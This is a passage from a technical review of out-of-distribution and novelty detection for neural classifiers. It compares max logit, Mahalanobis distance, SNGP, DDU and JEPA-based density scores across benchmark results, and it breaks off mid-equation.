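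The four types leave out features that hardly respond to class k, since their on-object scores are near zero. This excludes even features that respond strongly to something foreign to the class. The totals therefore show that missing familiar features matter a great deal, but they do not rule out a contribution from foreign features. The blur also leaves the object's outline visible, so features that detect only the outline may count as neutral.

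### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis, the first being that max logit would detect novel classes better than the Mahalanobis distance. For each class, max logit uses the features relevant to that class, while the Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix weights each feature the same way for all classes. The table gives the AUROC. Its last two columns use the easy and hard sets of novel classes chosen by Vaze and colleagues. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

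| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.878 | 0.726 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.454 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

Another score, DICE, keeps only the 10% of output weights with the largest positive contributions. It reached 0.868 on CIFAR-10, close to max logit's result, which suggests that the features supporting each class provide most of the signal.

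The second prediction was that hiding a familiar object would make it look novel. On the PASCAL photographs, max logit separated known from novel objects with an AUROC of 0.671. When the known objects were blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.540, so they looked almost as novel as the novel objects. This result fits the hypothesis but is a weak test of it, because a detector that responded to unusual features might also flag a blurred object.

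The third prediction was that training on additional classes would improve detection by creating more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer chose 10 known and 10 novel classes from CIFAR-100 and used the other 80 as auxiliary classes. They trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known and auxiliary classes. For both networks, they computed the max logit over the 10 known classes only. The auxiliary classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

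Training with auxiliary classes also made the features more specialised. With ordinary training, most of the 384 features were active on 30–50% of known images, where "active" means above a threshold that 40% of all activations exceeded. With auxiliary classes, many more features were active on only a small share of images. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones. The Mahalanobis distance on the improved features reached only 0.588.

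### Why the Mahalanobis distance wins elsewhere

The first prediction fails for many larger networks. In Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 ImageNet models, the Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 42.5%, compared with 49.0% for max logit, and it did better than max logit on 36 of the models.

Part of the conflict comes from the test sets. Dietterich and Guyer tested on held-out classes from the same collection as the known ones, while three of Müller and Hein's five test sets are far OOD data, on which the Mahalanobis distance often does well. The table gives FPR95 for three of Müller and Hein's models, with max logit before the slash and Mahalanobis after it. ConvNeXtV2-B is a convolutional network and the other two are transformers.

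| Network | ImageNet, hard | NINCO | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 51.1 / 53.8 | 31.9 / 30.3 | 40.7 / 30.4 | 4.9 / 1.4 |
| SwinV2-B | 52.6 / 81.4 | 38.6 / 58.2 | 47.7 / 41.5 | 13.0 / 3.5 |
| DeiT3-B | 67.2 / 72.8 | 55.2 / 52.5 | 61.9 / 47.0 | 34.3 / 5.5 |

On the hard ImageNet classes, max logit performed best with all three networks, as Dietterich and Guyer predicted. On textures and iNaturalist, the Mahalanobis distance performed best with all three. The results also depended on the network. On the hard classes, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing with Dietterich and Guyer's ResNet-34, but almost as good as max logit with ConvNeXtV2-B.

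The number of known classes does not explain the conflict either, since max logit did better in Dietterich and Guyer's experiments with six classes and with a thousand. Architecture alone does not explain it, because a change in training reversed the ranking of the Mahalanobis distance and max logit on a ResNet-50. With one ResNet-50, the average FPR95 was 49.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 75.8% for max logit. With another that used supervised contrastive training, it was 95.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 48.4% for max logit.

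Training data probably matter too. The three networks in the table were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes many of the supposedly novel classes. Vaze and colleagues raise the same concern about a ViT that detected novel classes unusually well for its accuracy. An encoder pretrained on these classes may have features that respond to the novel objects, which would let a distance detect those features as well as the absence of familiar ones. However, the Mahalanobis distance also beat max logit on a ViT-B without this pretraining, with an average FPR95 of 49.6% against 60.1%.

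Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the gap between the ResNet-34 and the first ResNet-50 remains unexplained. Differences in training method are a plausible cause, but the two experiments also used different test sets and measures. The conflict is evidence against the expectation that max logit will remain the better score as features improve, though it does not refute the account of how max logit works. Further evidence against that expectation is that normalising the features let the Mahalanobis distance beat max logit on the hard classes for two of the three networks in the table.

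### Novel inputs with large norms

If novel images activate fewer features, their feature vectors should have smaller norms. Both Vaze and colleagues and Wang, Vaze and Han observed this in their networks, but Müller and Hein report that it does not hold in general. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out that an earlier method, PostMax, relies on the opposite pattern, because it divides the maximum logit by the norm, which helps only if novel inputs have larger norms than familiar ones. They see no consistent pattern across networks, or even across the classes of one network.

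They also propose an explanation for why max logit misses some novel inputs. A class gives small weights to features that matter mainly for other classes. If a novel image activates such a feature at a strength of 10 and the weight is 0.01, the feature adds only 0.1 to the logit. The activation may be highly unusual for that class, and so be evidence of novelty, but it barely changes the score.

Their score, COSTARR, therefore concatenates the features with their weighted versions and computes the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the average vector for the predicted class. It then multiplies this similarity by a rescaled max logit. For one ImageNet class, the average max logit was 8.96 for real members and 8.14 for novel images that the network confidently assigned to the class. The average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37. These averages don't show how far the scores overlap,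 but the method also beat earlier ones in tests on five architectures. This is evidence that measuring only familiarity leaves useful information in the features unused.

### Familiar objects beside novel ones

A score based on missing features can fail when a novel object appears alongside a familiar one. If a photograph shows a dog next to an unknown animal, the dog activates the usual features and the max logit stays high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately. This requires a detector that can find kinds of objects absent from its training data, so they also suggest learning to detect any "interesting image content". A region with interesting content but few familiar features could then count as novel.

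They also expect deliberate attacks to be easy. An attacker only needs to change the pixels enough to raise one class's logit.

### Label uncertainty and novelty

Li and colleagues argue that scores based on logits measure the wrong thing. A low softmax probability indicates uncertainty about which known label is correct, which can occur with familiar inputs and may not occur with novel ones.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and found that classifiers were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet images. The AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6, so the scores made them look almost as novel as images of unknown objects, even though they came from the training distribution.

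The opposite error occurred with pictures of stripes from the textures data set. Classifiers were as confident about the stripes as about ordinary ImageNet photographs, and every logit-based score did about as well as guessing. Across 14 models and three OOD data sets, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. Max logit and two related scores also averaged over 60%. The largest model did better, but its max logit still accepted 45% of ImageNet-OOD images and 34% of textures.

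Li and colleagues found the same problem in BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, the scores failed to flag 95–96% of the pairs, about as many as the 95% that a detector unable to distinguish the two data sets would miss. On QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia, they missed 83–88% according to the paper's table, although its text gives a figure above 92%.

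The SNLI result is a failure only if the system should reject captions. SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART may be confident because it can label the pairs correctly. The blurry dog raises the same issue, since a good classifier should still recognise it. The stripes are a clearer failure because they may have no correct ImageNet label.

Combining the two kinds of score does not reliably help. Li and colleagues added a rescaled Mahalanobis distance to a rescaled softmax score. The sum improved detection of textures for some models but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

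### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

Instead of relying on one network, an ensemble averages the predictions of several. Bayesian methods similarly average over a posterior, a distribution of weights that fit the training data. Both make it possible to split the uncertainty of the average prediction into two parts:

H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + I

Here p is one network's list of class probabilities, E is the average over networks, and H is the entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain. The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty that remains in each network's predictions. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the networks' predictions differ.

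Two networks might be trained to tell cars from trucks. If a photograph shows both vehicles, each network may give both labels a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is then 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives "car" a probability of 1 and the other gives "truck" a probability of 1, the total is again 0.69, but all of it is epistemic. If both networks give "truck" a probability of 1 for an image of a dog, both terms are zero. Using only the epistemic term can therefore prevent false alarms on ambiguous familiar images, but it cannot detect a novel image that all the networks misclassify in the same way.

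Li and colleagues also argue that with unlimited training data, the posterior would shrink to a single set of weights and epistemic uncertainty would disappear, even though novel inputs would still exist. They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that had a Bayesian output layer on ResNet-18 features. As the training set grew, detection of novel inputs worsened toward the level of an ordinary network.

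In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) takes the opposite view, that model uncertainty should be the "premier method" for OOD detection because it directly measures what a model knows. Epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero inside the training set and high outside it, but Valdenegro-Toro concedes that real methods fall short. One example uses a network trained on handwritten digits with MC dropout, which switches off random units and averages the resulting predictions. The entropy of the average prediction separated digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, but some clothing had very low uncertainty and some malformed digits had high uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro attributes the confident errors to approximations and mistaken assumptions in the methods, not to the principle. However, the example does not isolate epistemic uncertainty, because this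 entropy includes aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty.

The defenders have a point about unlimited data, because additional familiar images do not necessarily determine every weight. If a feature is zero in every training image, its output weight has no effect on the training loss, so in a Bayesian output layer that weight can stay as uncertain as it was before training, however many images there are. A novel image that activates the feature would then produce uncertain logits. But this requires the encoder to have a feature that responds to the novelty, and averaging over output weights cannot create one. Dietterich and Guyer therefore expect only modest gains from modelling uncertainty on top of familiar features, and argue that the members of an ensemble need to learn different representations.

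## Training networks to preserve input distances

Researchers have tried constraining a single encoder during training so that different inputs get different features, as an alternative to combining several networks. This should make feature collapse less of a problem for detectors based on distance or density.

### The two-sided condition

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, express this as a bi-Lipschitz condition. For any two inputs x and x′, the encoder h must satisfy

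L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

where 0 < L₁ < 1 < L₂. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes from being magnified.

The linear classifier described earlier, which keeps x₁ and ignores x₂, violates the lower bound. An ordinary input at (1, 0) and a novel one at (1, 50) are 50 apart, but both have a feature value of 1, so no positive L₁ satisfies the condition. The encoder h(x) = (x₁, 0.1x₂) satisfies it with L₁ = 0.1. It places the features of the two inputs 5 apart, a distance that a nearest-neighbour score can detect.

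The condition guarantees little if L₂ is much larger than L₁. Suppose a normal input is at distance d from its nearest training input, and a novel input is at distance D from its nearest training input. After encoding, the first distance could be as large as L₂d and the second as small as L₁D. The novel input is therefore guaranteed a higher score only if D/d is greater than L₂/L₁.

### Gradient penalties

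Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) in 2020. It scores an input by its distance to the nearest class centre in feature space, and uses a gradient penalty to discourage collapse. For an output f(x) that is a single number, such a penalty has the form

λ(‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)²

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each input variable, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided because it rises when the output changes too slowly or too fast. But in this form it does not ensure the lower bound. For example, the function f(x) = x₁ has the gradient (1, 0), so its penalty is zero even though it does not depend on x₂.

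The penalty also slows training, because the algorithm must differentiate the gradient again with respect to the network's weights. In a residual network, each block adds a learned change g(x) to its input x. Liu and colleagues argue that forcing the gradient of x + g(x) towards 1 can push g towards zero, so that the block copies its input.

### Spectral normalization and residual connections

Liu and colleagues instead make use of the residual connection, the part of the block that copies x. If g multiplies distances by at most α, then adding g(x) to x changes the distance between two inputs by at most α times that distance. A block h(x) = x + g(x) therefore satisfies

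(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖

For n blocks in a row, the constants become (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ.

Spectral normalization keeps α small. After each training step, it estimates the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. If this value exceeds a limit c, the method scales down the whole matrix until the value equals c. For example, if the largest singular value is 3 and c is 0.9, every weight shrinks to 30% of its size.

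The bounds loosen quickly with depth. With ten blocks, L₂/L₁ is about 7.4 if α is 0.1, but 59,049 if α is 0.5. Liu and colleagues' proposition allows α = 1, where the lower bound is zero because a block with g(x) = −x maps every input to the same point. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) requires α to be strictly below 1. In practice, c can be much higher than 1. Liu and colleagues leave it adjustable because other parts of a network also rescale the features. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) set it to 6 in *probly*, a software package and benchmark, and the proof gives no positive lower bound for that value.

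Without residual connections, spectral normalization provides only the upper bound, and an encoder that maps every input to one point also satisfies that bound. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026), which adds normalized output layers to vision transformers, acknowledges this limit. In *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024) propose comparing features with learned reference vectors instead of constraining the encoder. They call the result distance preserving, but their proposition also gives only an upper bound.

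### A Gaussian process on the features

Liu and colleagues' detector, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), replaces the classifier's output layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at nearby points are strongly correlated. SNGP sets the correlation between the values at feature vectors z and z′ to exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2).

Suppose a function's value has variance 1 everywhere before any data arrive. After one exact observation, the variance at a distance r from that point is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0.01 at r = 0.1, 0.63 at r = 1 and 0.9999 at r = 3. The model becomes less certain farther from the training data. But r is a distance between features, so a novel input with the same features as the training input has zero variance, which is why SNGP also constrains the encoder.

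An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large data sets. SNGP approximates it with 1,024 fixed random cosine functions of the features and estimates how uncertain their output weights are. This needs only one pass through the encoder.

The original experiments measured AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The table gives results for a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many features per layer, with SVHN as the OOD data.

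| Network | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.781 | 0.882 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.879 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.876 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.923 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 |

On CIFAR-100, the two components helped only when combined. SNGP took 6 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 38 for the ensemble. With BERT, a language model, SNGP raised the AUROC for detecting requests outside the 150 kinds in the training data from 0.897 to 0.969.

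### One Gaussian per class

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked whether the special output layer was necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. It then fits a Gaussian to each class's features and uses the total density as the score. Unlike the standard Mahalanobis detector, it gives each class its own covariance matrix.

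DDU uses feature density to detect unfamiliar inputs and softmax probabilities to identify familiar but ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, including some that could have two labels, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Softmax uncertainty did not distinguish the ambiguous digits from the clothing. Feature density separated digits from clothing in a spectrally normalized ResNet-18, but the densities of the two groups overlapped in two networks without residual connections.

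When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on detecting SVHN images, DDU had an AUROC of 0.979, about the same as an ensemble of five networks. SNGP had 0.940 and an ordinary softmax classifier 0.944, so SNGP did not show the large advantage over an ordinary network that it had in the original experiments. But SNGP beat the ordinary classifier at detecting CIFAR-100 photographs, with 0.911 against 0.894.

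### Results on ImageNet

Mukhoti and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because they fool such classifiers. DDU was the best of the methods but still a poor detector. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 0.594, compared with 0.507 for softmax uncertainty and 0.555 for the better of two scores from an ensemble of three networks.

Hofman and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC.

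| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

SNGP did worse than an ordinary network in every column. DDU did better than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it was only slightly better on far OOD data and much worse on near OOD data. One possible reason is that a separate covariance matrix for each ImageNet class is hard to estimate, as described earlier.

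The ImageNet test may be unfair to SNGP. All the networks started from ordinary pretrained weights and trained for only 20 more epochs (passes through the training data), which may have given spectral normalization little time to reshape the features. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a follow-up on SNGP, reports lower calibration error on ImageNet for SNGP than for an ensemble, but a network can be well calibrated on familiar classes and still be poor at detecting new ones.

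The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods and says it matches ensembles at OOD detection. This agrees with the original CIFAR results but not with the ImageNet figures above. Researchers still report successes on smaller problems. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026), for example, a ResNet-18 with SNGP was more uncertain about OOD images than about familiar ones. On present evidence, these methods run at ImageNet scale but do not reliably detect anomalies there better than an ordinary network does.

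### Which distance to preserve

The bi-Lipschitz condition requires a choice of distance between inputs, and spectral normalization uses Euclidean distance between pixels. In a picture of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, with values from 0 to 1 and black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving the stripes sideways by one pixel changes all 3,072 values by 1, a distance of about 55.4. Adding an unfamiliar object that covers 5 × 5 pixels changes at most 75 values, a distance of at most 8.7. If L₂/L₁ is below 6.4, the harmless shift must therefore move the features farther than the new object does. With a larger ratio, the new object can move them farther, but the condition doesn't guarantee that it will.

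Liu and colleagues expect the condition to favour meaningful distances, because the upper bound limits the network's sensitivity to meaningless changes and the lower bound keeps it sensitive to meaningful ones. However, both bounds apply to all changes in the input, whether meaningful or not. Geodesic distances have the same weakness, since they are also built from a distance between inputs.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that stronger bi-Lipschitz regularization did not reliably improve OOD detection or calibration. They suspect this is because Euclidean distance between images means little.

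Preserving input distances works better on tables of measurements. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built prediction problems from real tables and artificial outcomes so that they could calculate how uncertain a model should be. A version of SNGP was among the three most accurate of the 19 methods they ranked. They also trained models on white wines, described by eleven chemical measurements, and used the models' uncertainty to detect red wines. SNGP was one of six methods with an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.982, but the Mahalanobis distance computed from the measurements alone had an AUROC of 0.982.

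Wizgall and colleagues then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both could still separate them with an AUROC of 0.954, but the best uncertainty method, an ensemble, reached only 0.666. In the table, distance was informative enough for detection without a neural network. When the distances were equal, methods designed to preserve distance had little other information to use.

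### Fewer dimensions and useful invariance

An encoder that maps 3,072 pixel values to 384 features cannot satisfy the lower bound for all possible inputs. If the encoder is linear, the input can change in at least 2,688 independent directions without changing the features. For any continuous encoder, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that every sphere in the input space, however large, contains two opposite points with the same features.

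Liu and colleagues point out that a network can greatly reduce the dimension of its inputs and still approximately preserve the distances between them if the inputs lie on a surface of low enough dimension. But the distance bound then covers only inputs on that surface, and an anomaly may lie elsewhere. Their proof for residual blocks also requires each block's output to have as many dimensions as its input, so it does not cover the layers that reduce the number of dimensions.

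The lower bound also conflicts with the invariance that a good classifier needs. For example, a network that reads digits should ignore their colour, but a detector might need colour to notice an unusual image. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) trained networks on ordinary handwritten digits and found that bi-Lipschitz constraints made the networks less accurate on coloured digits. They suggest that forcing a network to keep features irrelevant to its task may introduce spurious correlations.

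### Residual connections and reconstruction

In Charpentier and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints improved OOD detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but did not significantly improve it on CIFAR-100 or tissue images. Mukhoti and colleagues had already noted that residual connections alone make a network more sensitive to changes in its input. Most modern image classifiers have these connections, so spectral normalization may add little.

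Another remedy is to train with a reconstruction loss, as in the hybrid networks of Garrepalli and colleagues, but this loss sets no lower bound on distances. Charpentier and colleagues found that some features still collapsed completely with it and that it did not improve OOD detection. It made networks trained on ordinary digits more accurate on coloured ones, but did not have the same benefit on harder data sets such as CIFAR-100.

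Features can collapse even with a reconstruction loss. If x₂ is zero in every training input, a decoder can reconstruct the training data perfectly by always returning zero for x₂. The encoder can then ignore x₂ and give a novel input at (1, 50) the same feature as (1, 0). Reconstruction preserves only the ways in which training inputs vary. It can still help when novel inputs differ from familiar ones in those ways, which may be why oracle detectors did better on the hybrid networks' features.

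### Recognising wrong answers

Postels and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify a classifier's mistakes on images degraded by noise, blur or other changes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones was 0.850 for an ensemble, 0.833 for SNGP, 0.782 for softmax uncertainty and 0.673 for DDU. When networks labelled each pixel of simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, the AUROC was 0.854 for softmax uncertainty, 0.853 for SNGP and 0.467 for DDU, which is slightly worse than guessing.

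This test uses DDU's density for a task that DDU was designed to handle partly with softmax probabilities. The network can label a blurred image correctly even when its features lie far from the training features, and it can mislabel an ambiguous digit whose features lie close to them. An operator deciding whether to trust a prediction therefore needs more information than the input's distance from the training data, even if the encoder preserves that distance well.

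## Estimating density from self-supervised embeddings

SNGP and similar methods try to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. A newer approach uses self-supervised learning, which needs no labels, to train the encoder to give its features a chosen distribution, usually a Gaussian. These features are called embeddings. Some researchers argue that such an encoder must learn the density of its training data. Others have proved that, under certain conditions, Euclidean distances between its embeddings are meaningful.

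### Joint-embedding predictive architectures

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains on pairs of views of the same input, such as two crops of a photograph or two nearby frames of a video. The encoder embeds each view, and a prediction term in the loss measures how badly one embedding predicts the other. A JEPA doesn't reconstruct pixels, so it can ignore details the views don't share.

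An encoder could make the predictions perfect by giving every input the same embedding, so an anti-collapse term makes the embeddings of different inputs vary. Some methods penalise low variance and correlated features, some push the embeddings of different images apart, and others get a similar effect by training the network to match a slowly changing copy of itself.

*Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the anti-collapse term also makes the encoder learn the data density. The paper counts several kinds of model as JEPAs, including DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of an image.

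### Density as stretching

Suppose that x is a single variable with density p(x), and that training produces an increasing function f for which z = f(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of z is p(x)/f′(x). An even spread means that this density is 1 everywhere, so

f′(x) = p(x)

The encoder must stretch the line where data are dense and compress it where they are sparse. For example, if p(x) = 2x, then f(x) = x², whose slope is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1. Anyone who has the encoder can therefore compute the density from its slope.

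With several variables, the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the encoder's Jacobian measure how much it stretches space along perpendicular directions, and their product is the change in volume. If f is invertible and the embeddings follow a Gaussian with density φ, then

log p(x) = Σₖ log σₖ(x) + log φ(f(x))

Balestriero and colleagues drop the last term because nearly all draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its centre. This leaves their density estimate:

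JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σₖ log σₖ(x)

A low value signals an anomaly. The dropped term varies somewhat, with a standard deviation of about 14 for 384 features. But Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that the Jacobian term varies much more between images and so determines most of the ranking.

Real encoders are not invertible, so the density of an embedding depends on every image that shares it. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder can then stretch space too much around some of these images and too little around others. To remove this ambiguity, they assume that images with the same embedding are views of one original. The density of an original is then proportional to the harmonic mean, over its views, of the product of singular values, which JEPA-SCORE estimates from a single view. The assumption fails if, for example, the encoder gives a dog and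 a cat the same embedding.

### What JEPA-SCORE ranks as rare

JEPA-SCORE's correlation with the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 on artificial data from a mixture of Gaussians. Balestriero and colleagues also computed the score with DINOv2, MetaCLIP (a model trained on images and captions) and two versions of I-JEPA. They used 5,000 images from each of five data sets: ImageNet, two of its variants, handwritten digits and pictures of galaxies. Galaxies scored much lower than ImageNet photographs. The digits and galaxies stood out less with the I-JEPA version trained only on the thousand-class ImageNet than with the models trained on more data. The paper reports these results as histograms without an AUROC, so they don't show how accurate a detector would be.

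*Beyond Generative Priors* looked at the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest scores under DINOv2. Birds made up 60% and planes 24%, and many of these were ostriches and stealth aircraft, which are probably rare in DINOv2's training data. The score therefore measures rarity in the encoder's training data, but an operator usually wants to know what is unusual in a particular data set.

Lu and colleagues tested the same kind of estimate and found that it also tends to assign higher density to simpler images, as flows do. Within CIFAR-10, I-JEPA's density ranking had a rank correlation of 0.58 with simplicity, measured by how small an image is when compressed as a JPEG. DINOv2 was an exception, which they attribute to enlarging CIFAR-10's small images for a model trained at much higher resolution. They also trained the flow model Glow on one complex image, and its ranking still had a correlation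 of at least 0.84 with the ranking after full training. A ranking that barely depends on the training set is a poor estimate of that set's density. They did not retrain I-JEPA this way, though, and the low scores of handwritten digits, which are simple images, show that simplicity is not the only influence.

### The cost of the Jacobian

For an encoder with 384 features and colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, the Jacobian has about 58 million entries per image. *Beyond Generative Priors* approximates the score with a randomized singular value decomposition, which finds the directions of greatest stretching, and adds up the logarithms of only about ten singular values. The paper proves a bound on the error and suggests that the remaining singular values contribute a nearly constant amount. But it uses the approximation to steer an image generator towards unusual pictures, not to detect anomalies.

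The Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2 features already works well on common tests, and it takes much less computation than scores that require a Jacobian because it needs only one pass through the network. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.975 for this score over nine pairs of image data sets.

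### Coordinates still matter

JEPA-SCORE estimates a density over input values, so it depends on how those values are recorded. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the input is recorded as u = x⁴ instead of x. The encoder √u gives every input the same embedding as before, x², but its slope is now 1/(2x²). This reverses the ranking of x = 0.9 and x = 0.1, as in the earlier example with x⁴. A nonlinear change in how a camera records brightness could similarly change the ranking of photographs.

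Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 2 also applies to Gaussian embeddings. If the data already follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, an encoder that leaves them unchanged has a JEPA-SCORE of 0 everywhere. The densities at (0, 0) and (4, 0) differ by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, so an encoder that swaps these points, as in the earlier example, must stretch area by that factor at the first and shrink it by the same factor at the second. Its JEPA-SCORE is 8 at (0, 0) and −8 at (4, 0).

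Restoring the dropped term, log φ(f(x)), gives the same input density for both encoders. But if a distance or density is computed from the embeddings alone, the first point would still look normal under one encoder and very unusual under the other.

### LeJEPA's Gaussian target

DINOv2 and I-JEPA do not explicitly require Gaussian embeddings. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) adds this requirement through a loss term called SIGReg, which projects a batch of embeddings onto many random directions and compares each set of projections with a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections match in every direction, the embeddings follow a standard multivariate Gaussian.

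The Gaussian was chosen to minimise the worst-case error on later prediction tasks, which are unknown during training. A simple predictor does worse on some of these tasks if embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. This argument does not cover anomalies.

In practice, SIGReg is weaker than the theorem suggests. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) constructed batches of 256 embeddings, each with 64 features, that varied in only 48 dimensions, and adjusted them to lower the SIGReg loss. Every batch passed SIGReg's statistical test for a Gaussian distribution, as did 90% of batches restricted to 32 dimensions. Larger batches made the test stricter, but more projections did not. LeJEPA encoders trained on real images also produced embeddings that varied more in some directions than in others.

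### Finding rare cells

Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026) quantitatively tested JEPA-SCORE as a detector in *LeCellModel*. They trained a small LeJEPA-style encoder on measurements of gene activity in single immune cells. Most of the cells were at rest, while 1–10% had been exposed to a signalling protein, IL-10 or IL-4. The task was to find the exposed cells, and the encoder had no access to the labels. The encoder's small size made it practical to compute the Jacobian, which would take about 2,000 times as much computation per cell for a transformer with over 100 million parameters.

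The table gives the AUROC of JEPA-SCORE and of the best of seven other scores in each setting. CD14 and CD16 are two types of monocyte, a white blood cell.

| Protein and cell type | JEPA-SCORE, 1% exposed | Best other score, 1% | JEPA-SCORE, 10% exposed | Best other score, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL-10, CD16 | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.751 |
| IL-10, CD14 | 0.749 | 0.737 | 0.744 | 0.642 |
| IL-4, CD14 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.798 |
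| IL-4, CD16 | 0.667 | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.667 |

JEPA-SCORE outperformed the other scores most clearly when exposed cells were more common. The other scores got worse because those cells affected their estimates of what was normal. Each result comes from a single training run.

Distances between embeddings from the same encoder did much worse. For three of the four pairs, both the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores were worse than guessing. In one setting, a distance score had an AUROC of 0.27, compared with 0.84 for JEPA-SCORE. Karin and colleagues explain that the encoder packed the rare cells close together, which made them look normal. The Jacobian formula was also not enough on its own. It had an AUROC of only 0.50–0.61 when applied to the encoder of scVI, a model that learns by reconstructing gene activity.

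These results are good evidence that JEPA-SCORE can detect rarity. But the exposed cells were part of the training data, so the experiment did not test whether the score can detect novelty. Karin and colleagues leave open how it behaves on cells unlike any in the training data.

### When an encoder recovers the latent variables

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that LeJEPA's objective can make Euclidean distances meaningful. They suppose that each observation is x = g(z), where z lists the hidden properties of a scene, such as position and lighting, and g is an unknown process that produces the image. The latent variables z are independent standard Gaussians, and the second view of a scene comes from

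z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

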